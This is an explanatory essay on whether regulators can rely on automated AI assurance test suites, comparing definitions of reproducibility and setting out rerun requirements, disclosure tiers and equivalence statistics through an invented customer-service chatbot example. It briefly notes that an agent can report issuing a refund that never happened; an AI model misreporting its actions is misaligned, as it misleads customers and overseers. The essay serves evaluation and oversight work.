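# Reproducibility of automated AI assurance suites as a condition for regulatory reliance

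## What an assurance suite is and what it means to reproduce its results

An automated assurance suite is a versioned set of automated tests, with scoring rules and pass marks, whose results a company offers as evidence about an AI system. A company might use one to show a regulator that a system is safe enough to release or complies with a particular rule. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), a UK government guide, defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Automated tests are one way to do this, alongside others such as audits and impact assessments. They are attractive because someone else can, in principle, rerun them and check the results.

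In practice, a second run of a suite often gives a different result, and there is little agreement yet on what to do about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated tests of language models in January 2026. NIST wrote in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

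### One suite from start to finish

In an invented example, an energy supplier wants a language model to handle its customer-service chat. The consumer regulator wants evidence that the model states refund terms correctly and never gives one customer's account details to another. The supplier's engineers write 500 prompts, the texts that the model receives. Some ask for a refund, some try to cancel a contract, and some come from a person pretending to be the account holder. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar customer-support suite as its example. The engineers write down what counts as a pass for each prompt. They set the pass mark at 95% (475 of the 500) and label the package version 1.0, so that anyone can later tell which prompts and rules were used to produce a score.

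The harness is the software that sends the tests to the model, runs the model's tools, scores the outputs and writes the logs. The supplier's model is an agent, a system that works in a loop towards a goal, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or, in this case, a billing database. A harness for agents has to inspect what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent can write that it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, where success depends on whether a reservation exists and not on the agent's closing message.

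Each prompt goes to the serving stack, the hardware and software that use a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to generate answers. The supplier probably rents this stack from a cloud provider. The stack builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it chooses a token other than the most likely one; at zero, it always chooses the most likely. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator used for these choices, so the same seed gives the same choices as long as the probabilities stay the same.

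A model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. One cause is that providers process requests in batches. The guide also warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision.

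The next part of the suite is the grader, the rule, program or language model that scores an output. A simple program can confirm that an answer contains the right number of days for a refund, but it cannot judge whether an answer gave away too much about an account. For those prompts, the supplier uses a second language model with written criteria. Anthropic lists reproducibility as a strength of code-based graders and non-determinism as a weakness of graders that use language models. The supplier's suite therefore has two models whose answers can change, the one under test and the one that grades it.

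The environment is everything the suite runs on: hardware, containers, libraries, network, resource limits and the service that hosts the model. A container is an isolated package of software with its own libraries and settings, which lets a program run in much the same way on different machines.

The run ends with 481 passes, or 96.2%, and the supplier sends the regulator a report. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a 71-page sample from Singapore's AI Verify toolkit, shows what such a report looks like. It covers a model that predicts loan defaults, and it combines three technical tests with 85 checks on the company's processes. The fictional company answered "yes" to 32 of those checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to the rest.

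The supplier's board will use the 96.2% to help decide on the launch, and the staff who take over difficult chats will use it to judge how often the model goes wrong. The regulator will use it too, but it neither built the system nor works with it. Reliance means that the regulator uses the result in a decision without running the full test itself. The result's evidentiary weight is how far it should move the regulator's belief that the model treats customers properly.

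### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Suppose the supplier's engineers rerun the suite the next morning on the same machines and get 479 passes. Comparing the two runs tests repeatability, the agreement between runs by the same team in the same environment. The regulator then asks an outside laboratory to install version 1.0 on its own servers, and the laboratory gets 478 passes. Comparing this result with the supplier's tests reproducibility, the agreement between runs of the same suite on the same system by different teams in different environments. If the laboratory has to reach the model through the supplier's cloud provider, only part of the environment has changed, so the rerun is a weaker check than it looks.

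The laboratory could also write 500 prompts of its own and see whether the supplier's claim holds up on those. This is replication with new tests. It checks the claim that the reported score was meant to support, while a rerun checks only the score, so it can expose a gap in the original prompts that every faithful rerun would repeat. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Research*, from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cautions that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original results were correct, and that a single failure does not refute them. Validity is a separate matter, and concerns whether a test measures what it is said to measure and predicts behaviour in real use.

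Other bodies use these words differently, and the differences are large enough to change what a rule would require.

Measurement science has the oldest definitions. ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines repeatability conditions as using the same method on identical items, with the same operator, equipment and facility, within a short time. Reproducibility conditions keep the method and items the same but change the operator, equipment and facility. ISO treats the two as the ends of a range, with intermediate conditions between them.

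The International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, defines reproducibility in much the same way, but adds a note that the different measuring systems may use different procedures, whereas ISO requires the same method. According to ISO/IEC, a draft of a new edition went to ballot in April 2026, and the wording may change.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to research papers, distinguishes reproduction from replication differently. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it using the original authors' artifacts, meaning their code, data and scripts, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it using artifacts it developed independently. Before 2020 the ACM used the two words the other way round, and it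 swapped them to match the rest of science. Readers of older computing papers therefore need to check the date to know which meaning applies.

The most consequential wording for AI regulation is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose signatories promise reproducible evaluations. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted it. Its glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that other researchers and engineers can check or improve on them. This is very close to the definition in the National Academies' *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), but far from ISO's, because it doesn't require different equipment. The *Code of Practice* does mention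 reruns "in different environments", but under internal validity, as one way to show that an evaluation is free of methodological flaws. Because the definition concerns an ability, a result can qualify as reproducible before anyone has reproduced it. A developer may demonstrate reproducibility through an independent party's reproduction or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation.

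Singapore's toolkit merges the terms into one AI Verify Foundation principle, "Repeatability / Reproducibility". Under this principle, a system should perform its functions consistently over a period of time, and an independent party should get the same results from similar inputs. This describes the AI system more than the test of it. The sample report covers the principle with 15 process checks and no technical test. One check is whether the company reviewed that the same input gives the same output.

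The conflicts are easiest to see with the energy supplier's suite. The table applies each definition to three things a regulator might arrange, treating the suite as the method and the model as the item being measured.

| What happens | ISO | JCGM | ACM | *Code of Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's staff rerun the suite in the supplier's own cloud account | Intermediate condition | Not reproducibility | Reproduced | Reproducible |
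| A laboratory runs the same suite on its own servers | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Reproduced | Reproducible, if the conditions count as the same |
| A laboratory writes its own prompts and harness | Outside the definition | Can count as reproducibility | Replicated | Outside the definition |

The first row is the most worrying because a supplier could correctly call its score reproducible under two of the four definitions even if nobody has tested whether the score holds on other machines. A rule that requires only "reproducible results" would allow this. The rule would close this gap if it followed the JCGM's recommendation that a specification list, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

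### How close is close enough

The definitions mainly cover who reruns a test and on what. They are less specific about how close the second result must be to the first, and the EU text uses the word "consistent" without giving a number. Results can agree at three levels.

The strictest standard is identical outputs, which requires all 500 answers to match token for token. The middle standard is agreement within a margin, which requires the two scores to differ by no more than an amount fixed before the rerun, such as one percentage point. The loosest is the same verdict, which requires only that both runs fall on the same side of the pass mark.

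The supplier's run scores 96.2% (481 passes out of 500) and the laboratory's scores 95.6% (478 passes). If the model worded even one refund answer differently in the second run, the rerun fails the strictest level. It still meets the other two, because the scores are 0.6 points apart and both are above 95%. If the supplier instead gets 477 passes (95.4%) and the laboratory 473 (94.6%), the gap of 0.8 points is still within the margin, but only the supplier's run passes. With 495 and 478 passes, both runs pass, but the gap of 3.4 points is outside the margin. The verdict level can therefore fairly be called the "loosest" only when the scores are well away from the pass mark. Close to it, a difference of four prompts in 500 can change the verdict from approval to refusal.

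Even at the strictest level, two laboratories could hold the same 500 answers and still report different scores if the grader is a language model. Two runs that both score 480 may also have failed on different prompts, which matters if one of the failures was a leaked account number. As Anthropic points out, each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, and a task that passes in one run may fail in the next.

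Established practice gives little support for requiring identical outputs. ISO notes that tests on presumably identical items in presumably identical circumstances do not generally give identical results. The difference between a result and a specified value may lie within random error, in which case the test has not established a real deviation. By that reasoning, the laboratory's 94.6% and the supplier's 95.4% may both be too close to 95% to show whether the model meets that threshold. However, the standard covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. A percentage score fits reasonably well, but a set of written answers or a pass-or-fail result does not.

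Computing researchers have mostly settled on the looser levels. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* required results to agree only within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences could not change a paper's main claims. Reviewers for ACM SIGMOD, a database research conference, look for the same overall behaviour and expect identical numbers only on identical hardware. The secartifacts guidelines for computer-security research also allow a tolerance.

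*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish results reproducibility, where a reimplementation gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where varied experimental setups lead to similar conclusions. These correspond roughly to reproducing the margin and the verdict. The parallel with research papers is limited, because a claim that one algorithm is much faster than another can hold despite a few points of noise, whereas a drop of half a point would fail a supplier scoring 95.4% against a pass mark of 95%.

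There are three competing views on what a regulator should do with a result like the supplier's, though few authors hold any of them without qualification. The first is that the regulator should not rely on the score until an independent party has rerun the suite. The second is that the regulator should accept the score if a rerun comes within a margin the parties set beforehand, even if the outputs differ. The third is that the regulator should consider the test's validity first, because 500 badly chosen prompts will mislead a regulator just as much when two laboratories agree on the score.

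## The case for requiring an independent rerun before regulators rely on a result

The energy supplier in the earlier example wrote the 500 prompts, set the pass mark, ran the suite and reported the 96.2%. It also makes money if the regulator accepts that figure. At any step the supplier could skew the result in its own favour, by mistake or on purpose, and the regulator would see only the final score. An independent rerun lets a laboratory that gains nothing from a pass check whether it gets the same score.

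A rerun helps most obviously against selective reporting. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of reaching the 95% needed to pass on any single run. A supplier that runs the suite ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can report only that run. A laboratory that runs the suite once has an 80% chance of seeing the model fail, which would expose the problem. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who adjust the harness after each failure and stop at the first pass get much the same effect.

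*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against AI companies "checking their own homework". It partly blames the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on excessive self-certification. Its other examples, Enron and Wirecard, did have outside auditors, and the paper uses them to warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some of the original conflict of interest therefore remains if the supplier picks and pays the laboratory.

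They also want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of just validating the company's. A rerun uses the existing metrics and prompts, so it wouldn't reveal that the supplier's engineers had dropped difficult prompts from the suite.

### What exposed the error in the austerity case

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue for stricter standards because AI papers appear so quickly, and with such weak checks, that policymakers struggle to tell which are sound. Annual publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, to about 819,000. The authors expect companies, which know more about their own systems than anyone else does, to benefit from the confusion. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that oversees it.

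Proposed reforms to AI research in general include preregistration (publishing the hypothesis and the planned experiment in advance), larger samples with proper statistics, and publication of negative results. None of these is an independent rerun, and they weren't designed for companies' test suites. But a supplier that had to declare its number of runs in advance and report the failures couldn't present only the best of ten runs. The regulator would still need a way to check that the supplier had complied.

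Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main policy example from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in advanced economies since the Second World War averaged −0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who favoured austerity cited the paper widely. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams write that an attempt to replicate it failed because of missing data and errors in the original calculations.

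Thomas Herndon, a graduate student and one of the three people who found the errors, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results for a term paper and became curious when he repeatedly failed, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon, Ash and Pollin explain in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013) that the public spreadsheets did not specify the exact data series, years and methods. Reinhart then sent Herndon the working spreadsheet, and the three used it to come very close to the published figures.

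The spreadsheet also showed them how the original authors had reached those figures. A formula stopped five rows early and left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given each country equal weight, so New Zealand's single year of −7.6% growth counted as much as the UK's 19 years at an average of 2.4%. With all the data included and each year weighted equally, average growth above 90% debt was 2.2%.

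The formula error alone lowered that average from 2.2% to 1.9%, while the exclusions and the weighting together lowered it to 0.3%. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error and put its effect at 0.3 percentage points. They also restored the missing New Zealand years, which brought their own average to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on the data source for those years. They still maintained that high debt goes with slower growth.

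The failed rerun made Herndon suspect an error, and the working file showed him what it was. If he had started with the file and only rerun it, he would have confirmed the wrong number. A laboratory could make the same mistake by only rerunning the supplier's suite. If the grader counts some leaked account numbers as passes, the laboratory's copy will too. The requirement is much stronger if the laboratory can also inspect the code, scoring rules and logs.

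Herndon also depended on Reinhart's goodwill. According to Pollin's *Response to Charges on HAP replication of Reinhart/Rogoff* (2014), she told him to publish whatever results he wished. A company waiting for approval has less reason to be generous, so a regulator would need to require access.

The example is weaker evidence that a rerun would have changed policy. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention an argument that eurozone governments used the paper to support a debt limit of 60% of GDP, but that limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Governments had other reasons for austerity, and nobody knows what they would have done if someone had found the errors in 2010.

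### Are the most consequential claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, apply the argument to claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, that its safeguards are adequate or that it falls below some threshold of danger. They argue that researchers in most of machine learning disclose more when a claim matters more, but that the opposite happens in AI safety. They call this an "evidential inversion".

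Their main evidence is a table that rates the reproducibility of five kinds of claim. They rate standard image-recognition results as high, safety test scores as low, and conclusions about systemic risk as "near zero". They based these ratings on their own judgement, informed by published transparency indices, and did not try to rerun anything.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) recorded which of 13 companies had published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to reproduce their evaluations.

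| What the company evaluated | Companies that published results | Companies that published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | 3 | 0 |

The last column falls in the direction that Vishwarupe and colleagues predict, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend. As a share of published results, risk evaluations do slightly better than capability evaluations (one in four against one in six). The figures better support the simpler claim that outsiders could rerun almost none of these evaluations and that most companies published no risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are less willing to publish risk results because these could expose them to lawsuits, while good capability results help sell a product.

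The index counts only public material, so it misses anything a company showed privately to a government tester. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but some of the drop may come from stricter questions, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged.

Even relatively open companies don't require a rerun. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's framework 50% for third-party replication of its safeguard tests, because the company promises to publish key materials but doesn't require anyone to replicate the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues make a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies did their own evaluations, but key sections of the risk assessment remained redacted and third parties could not reproduce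 the main safety results.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers instead of asking companies to publish everything. The tier determines how strong a claim authors may make.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors must provide | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Full empirical support |
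| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Context only, and never grounds for release |

None of the tiers requires a rerun. The public tier makes one possible, and the controlled tier requires only that qualified people can examine the material. In the paper's invented example, researchers test a model on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel accepts their claim that the model stays below a danger threshold, but notes that the grader disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the researchers had not allowed for this in their threshold calculation.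 A laboratory that reran the test with the same grader would have missed the problem.

The tiers partly address the objection that some test material is too dangerous to share. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may itself help someone make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that medical ethics boards and classified peer review already handle sensitive material in confidence, and they suggest national AI safety institutes as hosts. This answer works for most tests but not for those in the restricted tier, which may cover some of the most dangerous capabilities. For those tests, a company has to accept a narrower claim.

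Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories, and suggest similar terms for AI, such as on-site access under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A laboratory can also test a closed model through the developer's servers without holding the weights. Companies may reasonably refuse to publish their prompts or scoring code, but that doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator's laboratory.

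Finding the reviewers may be harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They would exclude anyone who has written a paper with the authors in the past five years or received funding from the company in the past two. These rules protect independence but shrink the pool further.

### From a conference to a regulator

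The proposal applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It is, in its own words, "not a ready-made regulatory infrastructure", and it covers only highly capable general-purpose models, so the energy supplier's customer-service suite would probably fall outside it. A regulator could still borrow its central idea that a company shouldn't claim more than a qualified outsider can check. If the supplier refused to let anyone see its prompts, the regulator would treat the 96.2% as background information, not as grounds for approving the launch.

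A regulator may be able to demand the material, whereas a conference can only reject the paper, which the company can then publish elsewhere. For example, the European Medicines Agency doesn't receive patient-level trial data by default, but its medicines committee can request it (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). A regulator with this power should seldom have to accept a claim in the restricted tier.

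However, a regulator can't leave a question open as a conference can, because it has to decide whether the system may launch. When evidence is labelled "restricted", the regulator still needs a default, such as refusing approval until cleared staff have examined the test, or approving the system only for uses where the disputed risk doesn't arise.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a comparable rule for scientific studies. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2021), the agency would give "greater consideration" to studies whose data on exposure and harm were available for independent validation. The agency's science advisers had criticised an earlier version. According to NACo, the association of US county governments, they believed it would effectively stop the agency from using studies of pollution and human health, because participants often agree to take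 part only if their records stay confidential. The final rule did not bar such studies, but set out how the agency should decide how much weight to give them and allowed exemptions, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. A federal court vacated the rule the following month.

The advisers' objection is weaker for AI assurance. The confidential health studies were often evidence of harm, so discounting them would have helped polluters. In the supplier's case, the company that wants approval also holds the confidential material, and it can fix the problem by granting access. But a rule that required reproduction of all evidence would also discount a customer's report of a leaked account number if nobody could make the model leak it again. A regulator should therefore require reproduction only for evidence that a system is safe.

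### Cost and delay

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper, and they limit their pilot to five papers a cycle. Their estimate excludes secure computing, which they expect the host institutions to provide. At 50 hours each, reviewing 200 companies would take 10,000 hours of expert time before anyone reran a test. A large AI developer could easily pay its share, but a small firm with one chatbot might not be able to.

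Regulators could limit the burden of requiring reruns by exempting low-risk uses. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends asking whether a tool needs evaluation in its particular use, and then whether an independent body must do it. The same model might need independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Sharing facilities could also help. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that teams reuse test infrastructure and earlier findings about its controls, though it leaves to future research how to decide when those findings still apply.

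A laboratory could also check only a sample. If the supplier's grader wrongly passed 25 of the 500 answers, a laboratory that regrades 50 answers at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. But if only one prompt makes the model leak an account number, the same sample has only a 10% chance of including it. A sample of 50 is also too coarse to confirm a score of 96.2% against a pass mark of 95%, because each answer is worth two points. The laboratory would do better to rerun every prompt about account details and sample the ones about refunds. It should choose the sample after the supplier has submitted its full results, so that the supplier can't prepare for it.

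With exemptions and sampling, the cost of reruns justifies limiting the requirement but not dropping it. Cost remains a serious objection for small firms with high-risk products, which need the full rerun and can least afford it. A public subsidy or a shared laboratory might solve this, but either would need funding.

Delay is a harder problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues say a third-party audit takes weeks to months. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so a laboratory could finish checking a model after the supplier has already replaced it.

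Some evidence from medicine suggests that independent analysis needn't slow decisions down. The EMA has been testing whether its own analysis of patient-level data improves its reviews, and it hoped to send applicants fewer questions as a result. Its *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) reported that early lessons from ten procedures matched the expected benefits. This is weak support for a rerun requirement, because the pilot is small and the agency is assessing its own work. Reanalysing data from a finished trial is also more like regrading stored answers than running the test again.

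Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automated checks, and letting an audit's conclusions lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. For the supplier, this could mean a full independent rerun before launch and a smaller one after each significant update. But an urgent repair can't wait for even the smaller rerun. If the supplier discovers that its model is leaking account numbers, the regulator should let it install the fix based on its own tests and have the laboratory check those tests afterwards.

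## The case for accepting agreement within a margin fixed in advance

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a laboratory that reruns the energy supplier's suite will almost certainly get a slightly different score, even if neither side makes a mistake. A regulator can allow for this by accepting scores that agree within a margin, as long as it fixes the margin before the rerun.

The margin has to be fixed before both scores are known, because any two scores agree within some margin. If the supplier's test gives 96% and the laboratory's gives 92%, someone who has seen both figures can choose a margin of five points and say the scores agree.

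### How much scores vary when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents attempt the same 500 software repairs ten times in each of 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The setups combined three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop). Even with the same configuration, the best and worst of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

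Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file for a piece of code, while the other searched a whole directory for it. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A regulator that required temperature zero to make reruns agree could still get scores that vary just as much, from a model that behaves differently from the one customers use.

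The supplier's score should vary less than these, because the agents solved only 16% to 64% of their tasks on average, and pass rates vary most by chance near 50% and much less near 96%. But Bjarnason and colleagues did all the runs themselves, so their figures exclude any variation that a second team on different machines would have added.

### Variation within and between laboratories

ISO treats these two sources of variation separately. Its basic model for a single test result is:

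y = m + B + e

Here y is the score from one run, and m is the average over all laboratories. B is the laboratory's bias, the amount by which its average differs from m. The bias might come from an older software library or a different version of the grader, and it stays the same however often the laboratory repeats the test. The last term, e, is random error, which changes with every run.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Because B and e are independent, their variances add up:

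s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The within-laboratory variance, s_r², measures how much runs differ within one laboratory, averaged over all participating laboratories. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², measures how much B differs from one laboratory to the next. Their sum is the reproducibility variance, s_R², which describes the spread of single runs from different laboratories.

Suppose s_r is 1.0 point and s_L is 0.8. Then s_R is √(1.00 + 0.64), or about 1.28 points. Averaging n runs in each laboratory reduces only the random part, so the variance of a laboratory's average is s_L² + s_r²/n. The standard deviation falls to 0.86 points with ten runs and 0.81 with 100. It cannot fall below 0.8, because every run in a laboratory shares the same B. A supplier that averages 100 runs therefore knows its score very precisely in its own environment but has learned nothing about how the score would change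 in another.

Estimating s_L requires results from more laboratories, and two are far too few. If laboratory averages are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation based on two laboratories runs from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it. The regulator would have to base its margin on a trial with several laboratories, or on experience with similar suites. For this purpose ISO counts each combination of operator, equipment and test site as a laboratory, so one company can contain several. The supplier could get an early estimate by having separate teams run the suite on separate machines, but this would not reduce its conflict of interest.

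Once s_R is known, ISO's reproducibility limit can be used to check whether results from different laboratories are acceptably close. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s_R, so 95% of differences should be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × s_R, or about 2.8 times s_R. In the example above, the limit is roughly 3.5 points, and a larger gap suggests that something has gone wrong.

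This limit describes how far scores normally differ, which may be more than a regulator can tolerate. If a 3.5-point difference could let an unacceptable model pass, the regulator should ask for a more precise suite. Otherwise a supplier would get a wide margin because its test was noisy.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test, which many people would use to compare the two scores, is the wrong test for confirming agreement. It assumes there is no difference, so having too little data to detect one counts as agreement. If two laboratories each run 50 prompts and get 48 and 43 passes, the gap is ten percentage points but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A supplier could avoid a "significant" disagreement by submitting a smaller suite.

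An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the laboratories differ by at least the margin, Δ, and asks whether the data can rule this out. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests two hypotheses about the underlying scores μ_A and μ_B:

μ_A − μ_B ≤ −Δ and μ_A − μ_B ≥ +Δ

The laboratories agree only if the data reject both the hypothesis that the difference between their results is −Δ or lower and the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher. At the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must fit between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "Equivalence must be demonstrated." Under this rule, a small or noisy suite hurts the supplier because its wide interval is harder to fit inside the margin.

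Researchers justify Δ in different ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five percentage points because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points, and reported results at three and seven points as a check. That reasoning wouldn't support five points for the supplier, whose score is only about one point above the pass mark. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator, set its margin as a fraction of the natural variation between humans. Basing the margin on variation is sensible when the variation comes from an outside benchmark such as human disagreement, but riskier when it comes from the supplier's own test.

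Some researchers set the margin after seeing the data, by finding the smallest one their results would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls such margins "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. In one replication, the bound was so wide (0.427 standard deviations) that the paper recommends reading the result as inconclusive.

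A narrow margin takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to detect a difference of Δ between two setups:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation from run to run. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per setup and detecting a one-point difference takes 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Demonstrating equivalence within one point takes a similar number, 39 runs per laboratory, assuming the laboratories have no bias.

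### 480 passes against 469

Suppose laboratory A runs the supplier's 500 prompts and gets 480 passes (96.0%), while laboratory B gets 469 (93.8%). With a pass mark of 95%, the model passes in one laboratory and fails in the other.

If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(0.960 × 0.040 / 500 + 0.938 × 0.062 / 500) ≈ 0.0139

The standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points. The 2.2-point gap between the laboratories is about 1.6 times as large, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.11). An ordinary test therefore does not show that the laboratories disagree.

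An equivalence test with a margin of one or three points also fails to show that the laboratories agree, because the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 4.5 points. That interval fits within a margin of five points, so a regulator that had chosen five would have to accept that the laboratories agreed even though they had reached opposite verdicts.

This calculation ignores the fact that both laboratories used the same prompts. Comparing them prompt by prompt can change the answer completely. Laboratory A recorded 20 failures and laboratory B 31, but these totals are compatible with very different patterns:

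| Failed in both | Failed only in A | Failed only in B | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 11 | 0.7 points | 0.001 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 | 0.9 points | 0.03 |
| 0 | 20 | 31 | 1.4 points | 0.16 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the model had the same chance of passing each prompt in both laboratories, a changed result would be equally likely to favour either one. In the first row, all 11 changes favour laboratory A, which would then be as unlikely as a coin landing the same way up 11 times in a row. Something in one environment is probably causing the difference, and the engineers can start by reading those 11 prompts. In the last row, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the laboratories disagree about 51 prompts, many more than a reader would guess from the totals.

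All of this requires both laboratories to keep results under the same prompt numbers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand reasoning over to tools, kept the outcome of each test item but did not link outcomes across conditions, so it could not run McNemar's test and had to compare averages from just three runs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) takes the question-by-question approach further and distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. The energy regulator ultimately cares about generalized accuracy, because customers won't type the supplier's 500 prompts. But a laboratory only checking the supplier's score is measuring benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't matter that the engineers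 might have picked other prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, warns that the usual standard error makes the confidence interval for benchmark accuracy too wide.

To separate the sources of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. A simple model of this kind is:

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j − d_i

Here p_ij is the chance that model j answers question i correctly, a_j is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, so its conclusions can extend to questions outside the benchmark.

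They applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about formal arguments, but their answers to a repeated question were more consistent for the tables. Rerunning the table questions should therefore give a steadier score than rerunning the argument questions.

The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average but provides ways to check some of them. NIST describes splitting the variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, with no separate term for laboratories. Statisticians could add one to estimate s_L, but would still need results from several laboratories.

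### A guard band around the pass mark

Better statistics may explain the 11-prompt gap, but the regulator still has to decide what to do with one pass and one fail. Inspectors in other industries face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. The JCGM (2012) gives a formula for the probability that the true value meets a lower limit:

p_c = Φ((y − T_L) / u)

y is the measured value, T_L is the limit, and u is the standard uncertainty of the measurement. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, converts the distance from the limit into a probability. The formula assumes that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and that little was known about the item beforehand.

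Laboratory A's score, y, is 96.0%, with an uncertainty, u, of about 0.9 points, which gives an 87% probability that the model meets the 95% limit. Laboratory B's result gives a probability of 13%. Neither result is enough to decide whether the model meets the limit, and the average of the two scores, 94.9%, gives a probability slightly below 50%.
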